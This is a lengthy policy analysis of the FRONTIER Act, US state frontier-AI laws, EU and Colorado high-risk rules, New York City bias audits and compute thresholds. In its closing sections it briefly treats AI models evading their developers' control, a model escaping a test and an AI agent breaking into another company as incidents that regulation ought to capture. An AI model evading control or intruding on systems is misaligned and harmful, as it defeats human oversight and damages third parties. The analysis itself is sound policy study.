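The other constitutional problem comes from the FRONTIER Act's use of private assessors, the IVOs. Congress can't hand the government's power over one company to another private party. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission approved or changed them. It also accepted an arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) in which a private company worked out the figures for a telephone subsidy fund but the Federal Communications Commission stayed in charge.

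The July text looks more like the schemes that survived. An IVO could find a developer's safeguards inadequate and recommend changes, but it couldn't require those changes or impose a fine. Only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model. The under secretary would have to approve each IVO's methods before licensing it, and could order another assessment to check the IVO's findings.

The danger comes from rules that haven't been written yet. The bill requires the under secretary to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action" but doesn't make clear who must correct what. If those rules automatically required a developer to follow an IVO's recommendations, with no official reviewing them, the developer would have a much better case.

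A court defeat could also leave a gap in oversight. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version "might not survive review". If a court struck down the IVO provisions but left the ban on state audit rules standing, neither the federal government nor any state could require an adequacy assessment. The July text has no clause to prevent this, but Congress could easily add one that restored the states' powers if a court struck down the federal duties.

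### The three state laws

California's SB 53 is the oldest state law on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. The law also protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any or to undergo an outside audit.

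New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, largely because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be closer to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's law, it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a frontier model safety bill. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors list it, along with the California and New York laws, among the state statutes their bill is meant to displace.

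The July text would require more of developers than California or New York does, because it includes annual compliance audits and IVOs. A Californian who cared only about audits might prefer it to SB 53, but might hesitate on learning that California could never add an audit rule of its own.

### From a federal ceiling to a federal minimum

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and the sponsors have now tried three versions of it. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another objection, in the Washington Examiner, was that Congress would replace the minimum set by states with a maximum. LawAI, a legal research institute, called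 the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The July text is narrower, covering only three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. States could still regulate how a hospital or employer uses AI, protect children from chatbots, decide what their own agencies buy and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. The change won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Trahan's release on Capitol Releases.

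But the July text also dropped the three-year limit, which has attracted less attention. Under the June draft, a state that lost its power over frontier audits would have regained it around 2029. Under the July text, it would need another act of Congress to regain that power.

It is unclear which state laws the July text would displace. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. If "new" means created after the federal law, SB 53 would survive, since it is already in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. A developer and the state of California could each plausibly cite the bill, and a judge would have to decide between them.

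The June draft protected AI workers who reported violations, but the July text doesn't. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to both this omission and the preemption of state law. Employees could report incidents through the bill's confidential channel, but it wouldn't help them if they were fired afterwards. California's protections would probably survive, because retaliation isn't among the three preempted subjects. An engineer in a state without such a law would have to rely on general employment law.

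States would keep a share of enforcement. State attorneys general who opted in to receive developers' reports could sue for the same penalties as the federal government. But while a federal case was pending, no state could sue the same company over the same violation, and any existing state case would have to wait. The Justice Department could therefore hold up the states for years by suing and then doing very little.

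Trahan's November summary makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a loss of control. Under the July text, Illinois could not require a report within 24 hours. Under the November summary, it could, and developers would have to meet both deadlines. The SAFE AI Act outline takes the same approach as the summary, so by late November two bipartisan groups in the House had moved away from barring stricter state rules.

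### One national rule or stricter state rules?

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a risk-based national framework, and there is a strong case for having a single framework. A developer releases the same model in every state and can't sensibly make a safer version just for Illinois, so the strictest large state may end up setting rules for people in other states who had no vote on them. Differing state rules can also slow the response to an emergency. A security team that discovers a theft of model weights should be finding out who has them, not working out which of a dozen state definitions the theft meets. States also can't easily test whether a model can reveal nuclear secrets, because they don't have access to them.

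So far the differences between states have been modest. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely tracked the three state measures, which suggests that a company complying with one would already have done much of the work for the others. Costs could grow quickly if states began to require different audits. One state might accept a check that the developer followed its own framework, another might require an assessment of the framework itself, and a third might license its own auditors. Few people can do this work, and developers would be hiring them for three audits that largely overlap.

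The best argument for stricter state rules is that the federal government may not act, or may act badly. California had a frontier law in force before anyone introduced the FRONTIER Act. State laws also give Congress something to copy, as the June draft showed. *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthens the argument. Because the president can remove the people who run any federal AI regulator with real powers, a state attorney general may be the only official able to enforce safety rules against a developer whom the White House would rather leave alone. A permanent federal ceiling on state rules would give up that safeguard in exchange for a federal office that does not yet have an agreed budget.

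A federal minimum with a single incident form that every state had to accept would probably be better than either extreme. It would remove much of the duplicated paperwork, and states could still require tougher audits. The drawback is that developers would face some conflicting audit rules. But Congress could deal with these as they appeared, whereas a state that had lost its power to regulate could do little if the federal office turned out to have no staff.

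### What changes in January 2027

The FRONTIER Act's supporters tried to advance the bill before the elections. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer asked House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Unless Congress passes the bill in its last weeks, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both houses.

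Democrats will then decide which bills get hearings and votes. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair, and her plan goes further than the FRONTIER Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST experts would develop enforceable safety standards, and developers couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. This would be a big change for NIST, which mostly publishes voluntary standards.

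A Democratic Senate would also vet a nominee for assistant secretary more rigorously. It could reject one who seemed likely to ignore the job, although a long fight would leave the office without a confirmed head.

President Trump keeps his veto, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override it. His administration has pressed for limits on state AI laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He may therefore refuse a bill that only sets a minimum, while Democrats now have less reason to accept one that stops states from going further. If they can't agree, the state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them, and New York's takes effect on January 1. A deadlock would suit supporters of stricter state rules better than it would suit developers, so developers may be the most eager for a deal.

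## Which uses of AI are called high-risk, and how are they audited?

Several laws define high-risk AI by what people use it for, regardless of how powerful the model is. They list decisions, such as hiring or lending, and put duties on the companies that sell or use AI for those decisions.

Legislators still have to settle how much a tool must affect a decision before the duties apply. Suppose a hotel chain receives 1,000 applications for front-desk jobs. Software scores each résumé, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The recruiter might read only the 100 highest-scoring résumés, or might read all 1,000 and treat the score as a minor factor. Some laws would cover the software only in the first case.

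### The EU's list of uses

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, classifies AI as high-risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and elevators. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the AI must be a safety component of the product, and the product must need an outside assessment before it goes on sale. For example, AI that controls an elevator's brakes could qualify.

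The second route, in Article 6(2), is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The employment entry includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the hotel's tool is on the list.

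A system on the list can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The exemption is for systems that

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate applications;
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- look for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's judgment; or
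- do preparatory work for an assessment.

But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's likely performance at work, which is the purpose of the hotel's tool. The tool is therefore high-risk in the EU, no matter how little the recruiter relies on the score.

The company that builds or sells a system, which the EU AI Act calls the provider, first judges which category the system belongs to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act leaves part of the risk assessment to companies because its criteria are often abstract. The European Commission published draft guidelines with examples in May 2026 and took comments until June 23, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

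None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start for the Annex III uses on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on July 27 postponed them, as the law firm Cooley reported in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for the Annex III uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish its work. Once official standards exist, regulators will presume that a company following them complies with the matching parts of the Act. There is no record of compliance yet from which to judge whether the EU's rules work.

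### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law drops the term "high-risk" and regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). These include decisions about hiring, promotion and pay (Proskauer, *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*).

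The law mainly requires companies to tell people about the tools and explain adverse outcomes. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) includes in that category any decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity. A rejected applicant at the hotel would have a good case that the rejection qualifies. But Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the replacement eliminates the impact assessments the 2024 law required. The applicant could therefore learn that software contributed to the rejection even though nobody had studied whether the software was fair.

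The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Skadden, that depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine says that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it.

### Two federal definitions of "high-impact"

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, covers the federal government's own use of AI. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things such as jobs, housing and credit. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, keep people in charge of it and give those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, so the hotel could ignore it. If the Department of Veterans Affairs used the same tool to hire nurses and read only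 the 100 résumés it ranked highest, the tool would almost certainly be high-impact.

A Senate bill, S. 3312, would have extended similar terms to private companies. Senator John Thune, a Republican, introduced it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and others in November 2023. The Commerce Committee reported a rewritten version in December 2024, but the bill expired weeks later when that Congress ended. The rewritten *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2024) defines a "high-impact" system as one that a company deploys to make a decision, or substantially replace human judgment, about access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, government services or insurance. The 2023 version based its definition on the developer's intended use. The rewritten definition could therefore cover a general-purpose chatbot that a company uses to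 reject job applicants, even if the developer never designed it for hiring.

Companies using high-impact systems would have had to send the Commerce Department a report before deployment and every year afterwards. But a system would have counted as high-impact only if the company used it "in a manner that poses a significant risk to safety or violates rights". The hotel's résumé scores hardly endanger anyone's safety, so it would have had to report only if it concluded that it was violating applicants' rights, and few companies would admit that.

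The bill's other class, "critical-impact", covered AI used to collect biometric data without consent, to run critical infrastructure or in criminal justice. It was broader than "high-impact" in one respect, because it included systems that only "facilitate" a human decision. Software that helped a parole board could therefore have been critical-impact, even though software that gave a recruiter the same amount of help would not have been high-impact. Under the 2023 version, companies using critical-impact systems would have had to assess the risks at least 30 days before making a system public and update the assessment at least every two years. The Commerce Secretary could not have blocked a release based on the assessment.

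### One hiring tool under five definitions

New York City's definition depends most heavily on how the employer uses the tool. Its Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way (law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

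The law applies if the hotel's recruiter gives the score a weight of 40 percent, and experience and a writing test 30 percent each. It doesn't apply if the score's weight falls to 30 percent and experience rises to 40, even though the software is the same and still affects who gets an interview.

| Rule | Recruiter reads only the top 100 | Recruiter reads all 1,000; the score is a minor factor |
|---|---|---|
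| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered only if the score materially influences the decision |
| Federal memorandum | Not covered, because the hotel is a private employer | Not covered, for the same reason |
| S. 3312, 2024 text (expired) | High-impact only if the tool also violates applicants' rights | Probably not high-impact |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Covered | Not covered |

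When software ranks 1,000 job applicants and the employer reads only the top 100 applications, the software decides for the other 900, even though the employer may say that a human makes every hiring decision. A definition based on whether a person was involved somewhere in the process can miss this, so it would be better to ask whether a person looked at each application before rejecting it.

### How many real systems are high-risk?

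*Risky Business or Safe Bets*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, is the largest attempt to classify real systems under the AI Act. The institute collected public descriptions of 2,451 AI uses at 628 German startups. A language model classified the uses, and legal experts reviewed the results. The institute then gave each startup the category of its riskiest use. It couldn't classify 69 startups, or 11 percent. Of the other 559, it classified 142 (25 percent) as high-risk, 270 as low-risk, and 147 as subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. It found no prohibited uses.

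The institute concluded that the share of high-risk startups was well above the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 5 to 15 percent. But the Commission estimated the share of AI applications, while the institute counted companies, so a startup with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as high-risk. If each of the 142 startups had only one high-risk use, those uses would make up about 6 percent of the 2,451, which is within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, since some startups will have several, but the study doesn't show that the Commission was wrong. The institute also didn't apply the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would lower the count.

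An earlier study, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), rated 18 percent of systems high-risk, 42 percent low-risk and 40 percent unclear in March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The sample had 106 systems, according to the institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The unclear share looks much smaller in the later study, but the two studies used different samples and different versions of the law, so it's hard to say how much clearer the final text is.

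Many of the uncertain cases depend on details that a public description leaves out. In personnel management, the institute gives the example of software that plans shifts. It may be low-risk if it relies only on the expected number of customers, but it can easily become high-risk if it also uses the characteristics of individual employees, a change that a startup could make in a routine update.

Companies have good financial reason to avoid having their products classified as high-risk. The institute cites a 2021 estimate for the Commission that compliance would cost a firm with 50 employees between €216,000 and €319,000 for one product in the first year.

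### What an audit examines

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are a useful outline of what to check when auditing a hiring tool, even where the Act doesn't apply.

An auditor would start with the data. If the hotel's software was trained on the résumés of people the company hired over the past 20 years, and most of them were men, it may have learned to favor men. The Act requires providers to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to check it for possible biases. Deleting the applicants' sex from the records may not be enough, because the software can infer it from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

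The auditor next measures accuracy, which is hard to do in hiring. The auditor can check whether people with high scores did well in the job, but the hotel never hired most of those with low scores, so nobody knows how they would have done. One solution is to hire a few low-scoring applicants and see how they perform, though an employer may not want to.

The auditor would then compare results between groups. A tool may be accurate on average but underrate older applicants or people whose careers were in another country. To detect this, auditors need to know which groups applicants belong to, and many applicants don't say.

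The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and override it. Human oversight is easy to claim, so an auditor should check what the recruiters do. If they changed the software's ranking for only two of the last 1,000 applicants, either the ranking was excellent or they weren't really reviewing it. The auditor could give them a few résumés with deliberately wrong scores and see whether they notice.

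Finally, the auditor needs records. Suppose an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, and the vendor has updated the software twice in between. Without a log of the version, the input and the score, nobody can reconstruct what happened. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

### Who does the checking in the EU?

Most providers of systems on the Annex III list will check their own systems. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a hiring tool, a credit-scoring model or an exam-grading system checks it against the requirements internally and declares that it meets them, without needing an outside assessor.

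Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception on the list because their providers need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully followed official standards that cover the requirements. As long as no such standards exist, these providers always need an assessor. AI in regulated products generally goes through the outside assessment that the product needs anyway. An outside assessor will therefore usually check an AI system that reads X-rays, but not the hotel's tool.

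Self-assessment is cheaper, and a provider knows its own system best. But the provider also wants to sell the system, and an employer buying it can't easily tell a careful self-assessment from a careless one. EU regulators can investigate later, but by then the software may have rejected thousands of people. New York City instead requires an outside auditor for hiring tools, but has that auditor check much less.

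### New York City's bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, lets an employer use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often:

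Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the rates are 0.3 and 0.5, and the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. For a tool that gives scores, like the hotel's, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The usual benchmark is the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal practice on job discrimination. Under it, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and justifies a closer look. The tool in the example would have to select at least 40 women to reach that ratio. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool under that law.

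Auditors must calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, because a disparity between combined groups may not appear in the separate ratios. For example, a tool might select 30 of 50 white men, 20 of 50 white women, 20 of 50 Black men and 30 of 50 Black women. It has selected half of the men, half of the women, half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants, so every separate ratio is 1. But it selected white women and Black men at a rate of 40%, compared with 60% for the other two groups, so the ratio for each is about 0.67.

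Even a full set of ratios leaves out most of what an auditor should examine. The law doesn't require tests for bias by age or disability, or tests of whether the tool is any good. Software that scored résumés at random would tend to get ratios close to 1 in a large sample. A low ratio also doesn't prove the tool is unfair, since one group of applicants may have had more relevant experience. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool quite differently.

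The audits are also weak for small groups. The rules let auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because a few decisions could change its ratio greatly. If a tool selects one of four Native American applicants, for example, selecting one more would double their selection rate. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it means the audits provide the least information about some of the people most exposed to discrimination. Researchers found that employers had omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

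### How many employers comply?

That finding comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), the most detailed study of the law's early results. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices.

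These numbers don't show that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, may use one in a way that the law doesn't cover, or may have posted the report where it is hard to find on its website. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law.

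Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some may well have been right. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed its behavior without producing an audit.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories, and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it. This pattern is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they are. The employer that took down its report, for example, may have stopped using the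 tool.

An employer that decides Local Law 144 doesn't apply avoids paying for an audit, posting the results and telling candidates about the software. It also avoids creating evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court, which may be the greatest benefit. The fine for violating the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Applicants can still sue, although federal agencies have become less of a threat since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone.

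An employer can decide on its own that Local Law 144 doesn't apply, without telling the city or explaining its reasons. It must still obey the laws against discrimination, but its decision makes discrimination harder to discover.

### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting.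 Both work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits.

All 32 companies had published something. The review didn't touch employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be.

The city relied on complaints to find those employers, but the complaints system didn't work. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would have received few calls, because applicants have no reason to suspect that software rejected them unless they are told.

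The department said there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. With so few complaints getting through, the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations, to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. *Null Compliance* had said the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller found the department had this power and rarely used it.

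The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City, 2026).

The EU partly addresses the problem of employers exempting themselves. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must document its reasons before selling it and give them to regulators on request. New York could require the same of any employer that uses software to score applicants. A one-page form stating what the tool does, how much weight its score gets and why the law doesn't apply would take an honest employer less than an hour. The city would then have a list of employers to check, and a false statement on the form would be much easier to prove than an undocumented violation.

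## Which models and developers would be covered because of catastrophic risk?

Unlike a law on hiring software, a law on catastrophic risk can't wait to see what customers use a model for. The July text of the FRONTIER Act instead uses three tests. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers the harms developers must guard against. The amount of computing used to make a model determines whether the bill applies at all, and the developer's revenue and AI spending determine how much the developer has to do.

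### Which disasters count

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires more than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The frontier model must also have done one of the following:

- given help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
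- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes information that people can already find in a substantially similar form outside an AI model. It is less clear whether this exclusion applies when a model combines 40 scattered public facts into a working plan for a weapon, since each fact was available elsewhere but the plan arguably was not. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

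Some very large harms would probably not count as catastrophic. If an AI agent tricked two million people out of $1,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might treat them as two million thefts instead of a single incident. A model that reduced the value of a company's shares by $10 billion would not cause property damage under the bill, because its definition of property excludes the value of equity.

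The casualty and damage figures are not very controversial. California's SB 53 uses the same ones. So does a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale.

The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" doesn't widen the set of models it covers, because the definition includes only risks from frontier models. Even if a model trained with 10^24 operations could give perfect instructions for making a nerve agent, its developer would have no obligations under the bill. A specialized model for designing viruses might also fall outside the bill, however much computing its training took, because a frontier model must be general-purpose.

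### Estimating training compute

To judge whether a language model is over the bill's line of 10^26 operations, outsiders usually estimate its training compute with a simple formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula uses active parameters because many models send each token through only part of the network.

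Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (10^12) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would cover the model. If a second company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which is less than half the threshold.

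The smaller model may be at least as good, since it was trained on twice as much text and its developer may have better data or methods. It also needs only about a fifth of the computing to process each token, which makes it much cheaper to offer to customers. Developers therefore have a good commercial reason to build smaller models like this one, even if they never think about the law.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, and could put the smaller model over the threshold. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers and the developer trains it to favor the good ones. Suppose the model produces 35 trillion tokens of answers and the developer trains it on all of them. Producing them takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes six. If both count, reinforcement learning adds 5.6 × 10^25 operations, and the total is 1.04 × 10^26.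 If only the training counts, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the developer has no duties under the bill.

The July text doesn't give a method for counting computing operations. It also doesn't mention how to treat distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger model's answers, so the computing spent on the larger model is not addressed. A company could spend 5 × 10^26 operations on a large model, never release it, and use it to train a much smaller model that falls below the threshold. The large model would be a frontier model, but the smaller one that customers used might not be.

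### The EU and California

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower for general-purpose models, at 10^25 operations, so both example models would exceed it. Regulators presume that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The provider can argue that its model isn't capable enough to pose such a risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

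California uses the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, 10^26 operations, but defines large developers differently. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, regardless of how much it spent on AI.

| | Compute line | Size test for the heavier duties | Can officials reach models below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | No |
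| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Yes, by designating a model |

### How large a developer has to be

The July text sorts frontier developers into three tiers. On the first day of each month, the under secretary would assess each developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
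|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Release reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Adequacy assessments by an IVO |

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would be in the top tier. A developer has to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a tier, so one that spends $30 billion on AI and earns $4 billion would not need an IVO.

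The same rule lets a well-funded laboratory avoid both upper tiers. A laboratory could raise $6 billion from investors and spend $4 billion of it on AI over three years, but have almost no revenue because it hasn't sold anything. It could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations without writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor. If it kept the model for its own researchers, it wouldn't have to file a release report either. The government might learn of the model only if something went wrong and the laboratory reported it.

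The sponsors have already reduced this problem. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that the June draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July figure is $50 million over three years, or about a thirtieth as much per year. *Congress moves at tech pace* had objected that the June draft let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations, and it now calls this fixed. That overstates the change, because such a laboratory still has very few obligations.

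The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", so the laboratory might qualify as a large developer if interest counts. An average bank balance of $1 billion at 4 percent interest earns $120 million over three years. A safety law shouldn't depend on where a company keeps its cash, so Congress could drop the revenue test. Very few startups spend $1 billion on AI, so the spending test alone would still protect small companies.

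### Would the line catch today's best models?

Most advanced models might not be covered if coverage depended on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many of the models used "considerably less", and Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Leaving out reinforcement learning therefore doesn't explain the result.

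In comments on regulation reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs had advanced the frontier, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, models could improve faster even if training runs don't grow much.

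Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, pointed out that the statement is consistent with the company's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. But most duties in the July text apply only to the individual models above the threshold. Anthropic could release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing a report on it. If that model escaped from a test, the company wouldn't have to tell the under secretary, and the Commerce Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order to stop it. If all its models were below the threshold, Anthropic would have no duties under the bill, regardless of its revenue.

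McCandlish also said that relying only on the 10^26 training-compute threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. If the claim is true, the gap is a serious failure, because incident reports are meant to cover events like an AI agent breaking into another company.

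One company's figures can't show how many models from other developers fall below the threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If that is true, the threshold may work better for other developers, at least until they become as efficient.

### A threshold that can only go up

The July text lets the under secretary raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. A review every two years would decide only "whether an increase is warranted". Allowing only increases makes sense for the dollar figures, because inflation would otherwise slowly bring smaller companies into the upper tiers, but it makes much less sense for compute.

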